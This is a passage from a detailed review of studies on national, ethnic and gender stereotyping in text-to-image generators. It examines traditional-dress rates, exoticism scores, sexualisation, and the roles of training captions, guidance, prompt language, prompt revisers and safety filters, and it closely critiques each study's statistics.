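| A couple cooking at home | 44.7% | Not assessed |
| A group drinking coffee at a coffee shop | 42.5% | Not assessed |
| A group playing soccer in a park | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| A group jogging | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| One person working from home on a laptop | 12.1% | Not assessed |
| All activities | 28.4% | 15.9% |

The differences between activities partly reflect how many people were in the picture. If each person had a 12% chance of wearing traditional dress, independently of the others, a group of four would include at least one person wearing it 40% of the time, close to the figure for coffee. But a couple would include one only 23% of the time, about half the rate for cooking, so the kitchen itself probably made traditional dress more likely.

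The share of pictures showing traditional dress varied widely by region. It was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. When Gemini drew couples cooking, 19 of its 21 pictures for the Middle East and North Africa showed traditional dress. By income, the rate was highest for countries the World Bank classes as low income (53.3%), followed by lower-middle-income countries (41.6%).

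Region was a better predictor than income. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.43 for region and 0.28 for income. Income had no significant association with impractical clothing in DALL-E 3's pictures. Alsudais tested the two factors separately, so the study does not show whether income matters among countries in the same region. Some of the finer comparisons involve very few pictures per group, which makes their significance tests less reliable.

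Gemini, the newer generator, did better than DALL-E 3 only on traditional dress, which appeared in 25.7% of its pictures, compared with 31.1% for DALL-E 3. Gemini put people in clothes impractical for sport in 18.2% of the relevant pictures, compared with 13.6% for DALL-E 3. The gap in sports clothing is small enough that it could be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude only that Gemini showed no improvement there.

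Only the figures for impractical clothing come close to measuring errors. Many men in Riyadh wear a white robe to a coffee shop, so a picture of this may be accurate, but very few would play football in one. The "traditional" label also covers clothing from neighbouring countries, so a Tunisian in a Saudi robe would count the same as one in Tunisian dress.

The study generated one picture per combination, so the results for any single country are uncertain, though the overall percentages are not. As a check, the study generated ten more soccer pictures for one country, five with each model, and nine of them had both traditional and impractical clothing. This shows that an extreme result can be repeatable, but the check doesn't establish this for the average country because it used a combination that had already received both labels.

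### Automatic scorers preferred traditional dress

Developers and researchers often use another model to score how well a picture matches its prompt. Alsudais tested three scorers: CLIP, ALIGN (a similar model first developed at Google), and GPT-4.1 mini (an OpenAI language model that can also examine pictures). All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, even though the prompts did not ask for it. The scores below are multiplied by 100, and each scorer has its own scale.

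| Scorer | Pictures with traditional dress | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.51 | 32.83 |
| ALIGN | 26.63 | 24.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.96 | 74.44 |

The scorers also gave higher scores to pictures of joggers and soccer players in impractical clothes. These differences were small to moderate compared with how much the scores varied from picture to picture, but a developer who used the scores to choose among thousands of pictures would select more pictures of people in robes.

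When the study removed the country from the text and scored the same pictures again, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the pictures without traditional dress. The country's name therefore seems to be why these two had scored traditional dress higher before. CLIP still scored traditional dress slightly higher, perhaps because of something else in those pictures.

Clothing may not be the only cause, however. A picture with traditional dress may also include a tiled courtyard, a flag or a copper coffee pot, and any of these may raise the score by making the country recognisable. The comparison also doesn't separate clothing from country, since most of the pictures with traditional dress come from certain regions. A cleaner test would change only the clothes in a picture and score both versions.

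### When the country overrides the activity

If a prompt specifies only a portrait of a Mexican, a sombrero might be a reasonable guess, but it is harder to justify when the person is cooking dinner. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) use "exoticism" to mean exaggerating certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. They wanted to know whether such features persist when the prompt describes people doing an activity.

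They tested Stable Diffusion XL between March and May 2025 with 13 countries in the Global South and, for comparison, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The score for Egypt and hiking, for example, took three steps:

1. Generate pictures of "a person from Egypt" as a baseline.
2. Generate pictures of "a person from Egypt hiking".
3. Convert both sets to CLIP embeddings and average the cosine similarity between them.

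A low score means that adding the activity changed the picture a lot, as hiking should if it adds boots and trekking poles. If the score is high, the hiker looked much like the person in the baseline, so the country largely determined the picture. The last column below averages all the activities the researchers report, including some not listed here.

| Country | Hiking | Cooking | At home | At work | Overall average |
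|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| UK | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Australia | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Colombia | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| India | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Egypt | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Mexico | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Sudan | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

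The average was 0.40 for the three Western countries and 0.74 for the other 13. In Ghosh and colleagues' examples, Mexicans wear sombreros to cook, hike and go to work. People from Papua New Guinea are shirtless and wear face paint on a flight and in a grocery shop. Sudanese people stay in white robes and turbans, which the researchers acknowledge are common in Sudan but not the only clothes people wear there. British and American people wear aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf.

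The Egyptians appear with headgear and other details from ancient Egypt. Ghosh and colleagues first identified the headgear as the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, but called it a turban in the version published at a conference. The difference matters because some Egyptians wear turbans today.

It is unclear how many pictures the scores are based on. The main text gives 25 per prompt, but an appendix describes 480 prompts run twice each, for a total of 960 pictures. If the appendix is right, each score could depend on only a few pictures.

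Like Ghosh and Caliskan's 2023 study, this one lacks a score for two batches made from the same prompt. A high score could therefore mean that the activity had little effect on the pictures, or that the generator draws very similar people from that country every time. To use invented figures for the repeated batches, suppose that two batches of "a person from the USA" scored only 0.45 against each other because the Americans in the pictures varied so much. The hiking score of 0.37 would then be a drop of only 0.08. If two batches for Papua New Guinea scored 0.97, its hiking score of 0.91 would be a drop of 0.06, which is nearly the same.

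The researchers checked the pictures for cases where the score was misleadingly low, such as when similar clothes had different colours, and found none. Their examples also support their interpretation, since a sombrero worn at work shows that the activity had little influence on the clothes. Comparing each set with a second baseline batch would show how much of the gap between 0.40 and 0.74 remains.

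Generators stereotyped some groups within a country more than prompts naming only the country would suggest. When Ghosh and colleagues added "Indigenous" to prompts for Americans, the people in the pictures wore feathered headgear, even when the prompt asked for caps. In pictures of a parliament, Americans sat in chairs, while Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire. An Indian Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap in the operating theatre, while a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern and don't report how many pictures for each prompt matched them.

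### Less variety in some countries' pictures

In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan found signs that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew more varied people for some countries than for others. They compared the 50 pictures for each prompt with one another and calculated the variance, a measure of spread. It was between 0.1 and 0.12 for people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Canada, and below 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia.

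The researchers interpret low variance as a sign that the pictures look alike, which they attribute to generators having learned from fewer or more uniform pictures of less privileged groups. This is probably right, but the variance seems to measure the spread of the similarity scores, not their average. It would be zero if every pair of pictures scored 0.9 and the pictures were nearly identical, but also if every pair scored 0.3 and the pictures were all different. Reporting the average score for each country would remove the doubt.

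The high scores for the Global South in the 2025 exoticism study fit the first possibility better. If pictures of people from Papua New Guinea had little in common with one another, they would be unlikely to score 0.91 against pictures of people from Papua New Guinea hiking. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, so this is only indirect support.

### Sexualised pictures of women

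Ghosh and Caliskan had not planned to study sexualisation but noticed it when Stable Diffusion's safety filter blacked out some of the pictures of women they had requested, especially women from Latin America. They then ran the remaining pictures through a detector that estimates how likely a picture is to belong to each of five categories, including "neutral" and "sexy", which means sexually explicit but not pornographic.

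| Woman's country in the prompt | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The prompts all asked for "a front-facing photo" and differed only in the country. The researchers also report that pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised the breasts and hips.

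The scores strongly support the finding for Latin America, including Mexico, but they support the researchers' broader claim about women of colour less well. Indian women scored only slightly higher than American women, Egyptian women scored lower, and Ethiopian and Japanese women had the lowest scores in the table. The researchers called a picture unsafe if its "sexy" score exceeded its "neutral" score, and on average only the pictures for the four Latin American countries in the table met that rule.

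If the detector divides its probabilities among five categories, the average scores for one prompt can't add up to more than 1, but the two for Colombia add up to 1.24. The British score is 0.16 in the table and 0.11 elsewhere in the paper. These discrepancies make the exact scores doubtful, but they are too small to explain the gap between Venezuela and the UK.

Ghosh and Caliskan defend the detector by citing earlier work in which it missed some sexual pictures that people had flagged. They also point out that the filter had already removed 17 of the 150 pictures of Colombian, Venezuelan and Peruvian women, which probably lowered those scores. Both facts suggest that the pictures were more sexualised overall than the scores imply, but they don't show that the detector is equally accurate for every country. If it tended to mistake a sleeveless dress or a beach for sexual content, countries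 whose pictures had more of these would score higher. Asking people to rate a sample from each country, without telling them which country it was, would test this.

### Which absences are errors under the realism view

On the realism view, a group's absence from 50 pictures is an error only if the group is large enough that it should have appeared. Suppose that a generator drew each person at random from the country's population. For a group with share *p*, each picture would miss the group with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that 50 independent pictures all missed it would be:

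(1 − *p*)^50

| Group's share of the population | Expected number in 50 pictures | Chance that none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | About 1 in a quadrillion |
| 26.5% | 13 | About 2 in 10 million |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 6% | 3 | 4.5% |
| 3% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% |

Visible minorities, the official term for people who are neither white nor Indigenous, make up about 26.5% of Canada's population. If none of 50 pictures of "a person from Canada" showed anyone who appeared to belong to this group, the generator would almost certainly not be matching the population. But ethnic minorities such as the Chakma make up only about 1% of Bangladesh's population, so even a perfectly realistic generator would probably show none of them in 50 pictures of Bangladeshis.

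With 50 pictures, a group's absence is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold only if the group makes up at least about 6% of the country. For a 1% group, the chance of being missed falls to 5% after about 300 pictures. Small groups can also be tested together. If 30 groups each made up 1% of a country, any one of them could easily be missing from 50 pictures, but the chance of all 30 being missing would be about 2 in 100 million.

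Ghosh and Caliskan made 50 pictures for both Canada and Bangladesh but deliberately did not classify the faces by race, so their results can't be compared with these figures, but Rest of World's can. Almost half of Indians are women, so random draws from the population would produce 99 or more men in 100 pictures less than once in a trillion trillion tries. Most Mexicans do not wear a sombrero from day to day, so showing nearly all of them in one is also an error.

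The calculation works only for traits that a picture can show. A realist cannot tell from 50 faces whether the generator left out nonbinary Canadians or Bangladeshi Hindus. The calculation also describes a large set of pictures rather than what one person sees. If a generator matched the population exactly, a user who asked for four pictures of a Canadian would still see no visible minorities 29% of the time. A result that a realist accepts may also fail on the other views. Under the community view, a Chakma user who never sees anyone like herself has a complaint, however small her group is.

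### What would separate inaccurate markers from overused ones

Telling the two apart requires knowing how often people in a country wear or own the pictured item in the same setting. None of these studies measured that. The table shows how the comparison would work, with the examples that seem most likely to fit each row.

| How common the marker is in real life | How common it is in the pictures | Conclusion | Likely example |
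|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never seen | Common | Inaccurate | A pharaoh's headcloth on an airline passenger |
| Sometimes seen | Nearly universal | Overused | A white robe on a Sudanese man at home |
| Common | Equally common | Accurate | A white robe in a Saudi coffee shop |

The comparison has to account for the setting, because the same robe could be accurate in the coffee shop but not on the football pitch. Alsudais suggests using existing collections such as ActivityNet, a set of videos of people doing different activities, to learn what people wear for each one. This would be cheap, but people are more likely to film a wedding than an ordinary dinner, so online videos would probably exaggerate how often people wear traditional dress too.

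A survey would avoid much of that bias. Researchers could ask 400 people in each country what they wore the last time they cooked, exercised or met friends for coffee, and invite them to send a photo. They would then use current models to generate 400 pictures of each activity for each country. With samples of this size, each percentage would be accurate to within about five points. If 20% of Sudanese men had worn a robe the last time they cooked and 90% of the generated men wore one, robes would be 4.5 times as common in the pictures as in the survey.

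People from each country would also need to label the clothes in the generated pictures as everyday wear, ceremonial dress, another country's dress or something that doesn't exist. Just counting robes and headscarves would miss a robe with the wrong collar or a headscarf tied in a way nobody uses. Labellers from different regions and generations should work separately, since a garment that looks invented to a student in Cairo may be everyday wear for a farmer in Upper Egypt.

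## Where the stereotypes enter: training data, language, prompt rewriting and filters

A sombrero in a picture of a Mexican cook could come from several places. The captioned pictures used to train the image model may have linked Mexico with sombreros, or a setting used during generation may have exaggerated a weaker link. The language the prompt is written in brings its own associations, and a language model may have added the sombrero when rewriting the prompt. A safety filter affects which pictures the user sees, although it can't add a sombrero to them.

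To find out whether one stage is responsible, researchers need to change that stage and keep the others the same. Some studies of nationality already show that stereotypes can arise without prompt rewriting. Stable Diffusion has no built-in prompt reviser, yet it depicted Mexicans wearing sombreros to work.

### Ordinary pictures rarely name a country

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined which countries English training captions refer to in three public collections, including Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the data behind Stable Diffusion. For each of 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, they sampled up to a million captions and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the country, if any, each caption referred to. They then discarded pictures that did not show the subject.

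The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that gave a location. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, however, South America's share was 26.4%.

More than half of the captions gave no location at all, and the share varied greatly by subject.

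| Subject | Re-LAION captions with no location |
|---|---|
| Living room | 84.8% |
| Kitchen | 83.0% |
| Car | 66.8% |
| House | 37.1% |
| Flag | 19.8% |
| Hotel | 16.8% |

People tend to name a place when it matters to the reader. A hotel's website has to say where the hotel is, but a shop selling kitchen cabinets has no reason to name the country in the photograph. So even though Egypt has more kitchens than flags or hotels, the word "Egypt" will appear with far more photographs of flags and hotels.

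The study counted objects and scenery, but the same habit would distort pictures of people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs of Egyptians show traditional dress. If captions name Egypt for 80 of those 100 but only 90 of the other 900, the model trains on 170 pictures labelled "Egypt". Traditional dress appears in 47% of them, compared with 10% of all the photographs, even though every caption is accurate.

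Captions probably have a similar effect on the word "nonbinary". The caption on a photograph of a nonbinary accountant at work is likely to give the person's name or job title. The word is more useful in a caption about a Pride march, or on a stock picture like the one of the pink-haired teenager in the Cass Review. This could explain the flags and lettering in early generated pictures, but testing it would require photographs of people whose gender researchers knew from another source.

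More pictures of a country do not guarantee more varied ones. In the Re-LAION training dataset, the correlation between the number of pictures and their variety averaged only 0.54. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. The Mexican pictures covered more subjects, but these included police and migrants, so the greater variety did not make them more flattering.

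Basu and colleagues also compared the training pictures with the output of Stable Diffusion 1.3, using 250 generated pictures for each combination of subject and country. The training pictures were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, which looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the same range. For example, generated Indian cars looked old and dilapidated, while the Indian cars in the training pictures varied widely.

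The data contained the variety that the generated pictures lacked, so something in training or generation must have narrowed it. Framing explains part of the gap, since the generated pictures were often close-ups while the real ones had more varied surroundings, but it doesn't explain why the cars were in bad condition.

### How much of the bias the captions predict

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested the connection between captions and generated pictures more directly. They used software to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, which is older and smaller than the collection behind Stable Diffusion. For words such as "sailor", they calculated what share of the pictures with that word in the caption showed women. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 draw 100 pictures for each word and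 calculated the share of women again.

The two shares had a correlation of 0.80. Squaring this gives 0.64, so the captions predicted about 64% of the variation between words in how often Stable Diffusion drew women. This doesn't mean that 64% of the pictures were stereotyped. The other 36% or so of the variation could come from indirect associations between words, from training, or from generation.

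The study is good evidence that training data explains much of the bias between men and women, although it did not retrain Stable Diffusion on different captions, which would be the decisive test of cause and effect. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who did not look white. The gender labels covered only men and women, so the study gives no estimate for nonbinary people.

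Some associations in the captions match pictures from the nationality studies. People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures captioned with crime-related words as in the collection overall. Men in this group were also strongly associated with firearms and the military, which may help explain why "an Iraqi man" could produce images of war. The distinctive topics for white people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers.

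Developers also filter the data before training. LAION and a similar collection, DataComp, kept only pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close enough to those of their captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports rerunning DataComp's filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs and keeping the 30% with the closest matches. The filter discarded captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" at much higher rates than captions with other identity words.

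The filter had no rule for removing these words. The captions may have come from websites that describe their pictures badly, though the researchers acknowledge that they could not check this at scale. A more worrying possibility is that CLIP associates "transgender" with a particular look, in which case the filter will tend to discard captions of transgender people who look different and keep the stereotyped ones.

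### Guidance exaggerates what is distinctive

A setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture. At each step, the image model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once with a blank prompt. Guidance then amplifies the difference between the two predictions. In slightly simplified notation, *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the formula as:

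guided prediction = ε(blank) + *w* × (ε(prompt) − ε(blank))

Here ε is the predicted noise and *w* is the strength of guidance. At *w* = 1, the blank predictions cancel and the model uses its prediction for the prompt. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes pictures that match the prompt from pictures in general.

A simplified case shows what this could do to a national marker. Suppose that the share of each kind of picture is proportional to:

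*p*(*x*|*c*)^*w* × *p*(*x*)^(1−*w*)

In this expression, *p*(*x*|*c*) is how common a kind of picture is for the country and *p*(*x*) is how common it is overall. Assume that pictures differ only in whether they contain a certain hat, which appears in 60% of the country's pictures and 1% of all pictures. At *w* = 2:

- With the hat: 0.60² / 0.01 = 36
- Without the hat: 0.40² / 0.99 ≈ 0.16
- Share with the hat: 36 / (36 + 0.16) ≈ 99.6%

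A majority becomes almost everyone, without any change to the training data. The same calculation with other invented features gives very different results.

| Feature | Share of the country's pictures | Share of all pictures | Share at *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National hat | 60% | 1% | 99.6% |
| Rare ceremonial mask | 5% | 0.1% | 73% |
| Smile | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Business suit | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

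The smile stays at 60% because it is equally common everywhere. The mask appears in only one in twenty of the country's pictures, but it is even rarer elsewhere, so guidance makes it common. Business suits become even rarer. Such guidance would turn an accurate but uneven set of pictures into something close to a caricature.

Real generators only approximate this calculation. Bradley and Nakkiran proved in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) that neither of two standard methods for removing the noise produces exactly this distribution. The direction of the effect is less doubtful, and *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as concentrating on the most common kinds of picture for a prompt and suppressing rarer ones.

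Researchers can easily isolate the effect of guidance by changing its scale, *w*, while keeping the model and prompts the same. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tested five settings with prompts about occupations. For the open model FLUX.2, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across the settings averaged 15.9 percentage points. A modified form of guidance reduced this to 8.4 points.

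Most of the effect in FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 arose at lower guidance settings. This fits the simplified case, where the hat's share rises from 60% to 99.6% between *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 and can hardly rise further. But the study measured men and women at work. Repeating the study with "a person from Mexico" and counting hats at each setting would show how much guidance contributes to national stereotypes.

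### The language of the prompt

A Finnish prompt for a picture of a German should still produce a picture of a German. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, January 2026) tests whether it does, using 171 cultural identities, mostly nationalities, and 14 languages. Native speakers checked and corrected the translations. The title stands for "Surface over Semantics", meaning that the language of the prompt outweighs what the prompt says.

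They tested seven open models: AltDiffusion-m9, Kandinsky 2.1, Kandinsky 3, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. For each language, the 1,539 prompts asked for a person, a woman or a man of each identity in three slightly different wordings. The score for a German requested in Finnish is:

SoS = cos(picture, average picture of Germans) − cos(picture, average picture from Finnish prompts)

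The German average includes pictures of Germans requested in every language, and the Finnish-prompt average includes pictures of people of every identity requested in Finnish. A picture with a similarity of 0.70 to the German average and 0.78 to the Finnish-prompt average would score −0.08. A negative score means that the language mattered more than the nationality.

Six of the seven models had a negative average, with Stable Diffusion XL the lowest at −0.048. AltDiffusion, which was trained on several languages, averaged 0.05. It did worse in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training did not explicitly include.

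The researchers also report that every model except AltDiffusion had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two languages. But they defined "strong" as being in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter would qualify even if every effect were tiny.

Human judgments support the score. Annotators from German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds chose which of five cultures best fit each of 450 pictures. The score matched their majority choice 74% of the time, or 79% when English prompts were excluded.

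To locate the effect, Holtermann and colleagues stopped the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 at every fourth layer and generated pictures from the partly processed prompts. The influence of the language grew in the later layers, which suggests that the problem starts in the text encoder, before the image model generates anything. The results from the early layers are weak evidence, though, because some of those pictures were little more than noise and could not resemble any nationality.

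Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and one Stable Diffusion model drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures. For prompts in Hindi, Arabic and several other languages, Kandinsky 3 tended to draw dreamlike scenes with butterflies. Butterflies aren't part of any common stereotype about Indians or Arabs, so they probably appear because the text encoder can't process the words well.

In the study, the pictures FLUX made from Chinese prompts matched 13 of the 21 listed visual stereotypes of Chinese people (61.9%). The researchers had a model describe the pictures, picked out the words most distinctive of Chinese prompts, and checked them against the SeeGULL list of stereotypes. The percentage is therefore a share of the words on the list, not of the pictures.

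Those 21 words include "rice" and "tea", along with "short", "thin", "clear", "left" and "blonde". Several would fit a description of almost anyone, so matching them is poor evidence of stereotyping. The measure can also miss obvious stereotypes. The only word on the Finnish list was "sauna", so FLUX covered 0% of it and would have done so even if every picture had shown a snowy forest.

These results apply most directly to open models that receive the user's words unchanged. In the tests by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 translated every prompt into English while revising it, but GPT Image 1.5 returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English. Translation can prevent the text encoder from misreading Finnish, but it also means that a language model can determine what a Finnish scene contains.

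### What the prompt reviser adds

Urman and colleagues built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW to examine this step separately. They wrote 280 everyday prompts in English, 20 in each of 14 areas of life, then added a place to each prompt and translated it for 31 combinations of language and country. They submitted these and the originals, 8,960 prompts in all, to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They analysed the revised prompts as text before looking at any pictures.

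One Arabic prompt to DALL-E 3 was for "a person doing sports in Egypt". The revised version described someone running beside the Nile in Cairo in light sports clothes, while "the historic pyramids loom in the background". The clothes suited the activity, so someone counting only traditional dress would find nothing wrong, even though the revision added a tourist landmark that the user did not ask for.

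The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the revised prompt. They call this markedness:

markedness = 1 − cos(revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with a place)

In the runner example, the score compares the revised version of "a person doing sports" with the Egyptian version. A high score isn't necessarily bad, since an Egyptian street should differ from an American one. Comparing scores across countries is more useful, because it shows which countries need the fewest changes from the reviser's default.

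The second score measures whether the reviser uses the same few words for a country whatever the subject:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the words added for a country, excluding place names, that are distinctive of that country. Spread is the share of the 280 prompts to which the reviser added at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. "Pyramid" was one of DALL-E 3's ten most distinctive words for Egypt, so the runner prompt counts towards Egypt's spread.

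| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Markedness | United States (0.21–0.31), United Kingdom (0.24–0.35), then Germany | Finland in Finnish (up to 0.47), then Middle Eastern and North African countries |
| Flattening | United States, Germany, Romania | Finland in Swedish (up to 0.55), Switzerland in all three languages (above 0.48) |

The markedness results support the claim that these systems treat the United States as the default. The ranking was moderately consistent across the three systems, although some countries ranked differently. DALL-E 3's baseline is harder to interpret because the system sometimes added several ethnicities to prompts that named no place, a result of its developer's efforts to vary the people shown.

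Flattening is less clearly specific to non-Western countries, since Finland and Switzerland scored highest. This is partly because the formula averages prevalence and spread, so one can make up for the other, even though the researchers argue that flattening requires both to be high. In Swiss and Nordic prompts, only 15–22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, while 77–96% of prompts contained one of the top ten words.

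For example, a country with a prevalence of 0.16 and a spread of 0.94 scores 0.55, while a country that is moderately high on both, at 0.45 and 0.55, scores 0.50. A geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers' product) would reverse the order, giving 0.39 for the first country and 0.50 for the second. Because the ranking depends on the type of mean, "Finland is flattened more than Egypt" is a weaker finding than "the reviser adds snow and pine trees to most Finnish scenes".

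The added words are the clearest evidence of stereotyping. For Saudi Arabia, the revisers added deserts, palms and robes to prompts on many subjects. "Sombrero" was among the ten most distinctive words for Mexico in DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, but not in GPT Image 1.5, whose top ten included tacos, murals, marigolds and *papel picado*, the cut-paper decorations used at festivals.

### Testing the reviser on other image models

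Even when a revised prompt contains stereotyped words, the image model might have drawn the pyramids without them. To test the effect of revision, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revised versions to two open models without a reviser, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept all other settings the same. They used these models because users cannot turn off revision in the commercial systems.

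The experiment covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with all prompts in English to avoid the effects of other languages. A third model described each picture, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions. The table lists some of the words that became significantly more common.

| Country | Word in the description | Image model | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
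|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "union", as in Union Jack | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | "union", as in Union Jack | SDXL | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| United Kingdom | "rain" | Flux | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | "desert" | Flux | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | "kurta", a long shirt | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | "suburban" | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |

The average flattening score for the pictures rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones for revised text, because here the researchers appear to have added prevalence and spread instead of averaging them. The score for British pictures from Flux was 1.29, and an average of two shares cannot exceed 1.

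India was a partial exception. Both image models included Indian markers when given the original prompts, such as bindis (forehead marks) and dhotis (wrapped garments). The reviser added others, such as marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (floor patterns). With SDXL, revision did not significantly increase the markedness of the Indian pictures. Fixing only the reviser would probably improve pictures of Britain more than pictures of India.

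Markedness also rose for the United States, even though it may be the country closest to the default. With Flux, the typical increase was larger there than in the other three countries, as the revised prompts added stock American settings: suburbs, diners and backyards.

Revised prompts are usually much longer than the originals, and any added detail could make the pictures more elaborate. A useful control would be a rewrite of the same length that added details about lighting and composition but nothing about the country. But length alone is unlikely to produce Union Jacks, so the specific words are stronger evidence than the overall scores.

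This experiment shows cause and effect only for four English-speaking settings and one reviser, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers chose for GPT Image 1.5. It also can't show what the commercial image models would have drawn from the original prompts. In the three commercial systems, an average of 33–46% of the words most distinctive of a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive in its revised prompts. The rest may have come from the image models, or from differences in how people, objects and scenes are described.

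Urman and colleagues added a smaller test for Switzerland to see whether the result held outside English-speaking countries. They compared pictures from German, French or Italian prompts with pictures from the same prompts in English, before and after revision. Revision added fondue and lederhosen, the leather shorts associated mainly with Bavaria and Austria. The pictures from revised prompts differed substantially from the baseline, but the researchers give no separate figure for the effect of language, so it is unclear how much language mattered relative to revision.

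### How a filter can hide a group

Safety filters can remove people from the results because of associations the image model learned much earlier. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) reports that many words for queer identities in LAION-400M appeared with sexual topics. The same was true of "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". Captions of ordinary couples rarely call them heterosexual, so the captions that do use the word are unusual.

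An image model trained on such captions may draw a sexual picture when the prompt asks for a transgender woman at an office party, and the filter then blocks it. Ungless and colleagues concluded that filters probably contribute to the erasure of non-cisgender people while often failing to stop harmful pictures.

This can happen even if the filter is equally accurate for every group. In the following invented example, the filter blocks 90% of sexual pictures and 1% of other pictures.

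| Prompt | Sexual pictures before filtering | Pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "a woman" | 2% | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.8% |
| "a transgender woman" | 20% | 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 1% = 18.8% |

The filter blocks nearly seven times as many pictures for the second prompt, although its error rates are the same. Loosening it would let through more unwanted sexual pictures, so the better solution is to stop the image model from producing them. A filter that refuses the word "transgender" is a different problem, because it blocks the request regardless of what the picture would have shown.

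*SoUnD Framework* warns that filtering sexual pictures out of the training data could remove nearly half of the examples of some identity words. The remaining examples might be better, but with fewer of them, a model could learn those words poorly. The study suggests adding other pictures to restore the balance, or labelling the sexual content so that a model can recognise it without generating it.

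Filters can also block images of some parts of life in a country. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China in WORLDVIEW and 66% of those about Taiwan, but less than 17% of those about the English-speaking countries. Each prompt was tried up to 25 times before it counted as refused. Users could still get pictures of Chinese food and festivals, but seldom of elections or protests.

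Among newer systems, by contrast, Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts, and GPT Image 1.5 refused at most 20% in any subject area, with no major differences between countries. The evidence that filters erase transgender people comes from 2022 generators, so it also needs to be updated with tests of newer systems.

### A test for nonbinary prompts

Urman and colleagues suggest that their method would work for gender too. Researchers could write prompts about people of different genders in many situations and measure which groups the reviser marks or flattens most. No published study appears to have done this with nonbinary prompts, so it is unknown whether the pink hair in some commercial pictures came from the reviser or the image model.

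The test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write 280 everyday prompts for "a person", "a woman", "a man" and "a nonbinary person", then check the revised versions for mentions of hair colour, piercings, flags and clothing. They would also need to check whether the reviser kept the word "nonbinary", because removing it or replacing it with "androgynous" would change the request the image model receives.

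They would then give the original and revised prompts to an open image model. *Strike a POSE* compared pictures of men and women by starting both from the same random noise, so that only the gender word could cause a difference. Using the same noise for the original and revised prompts would make the reviser's effect easier to see.

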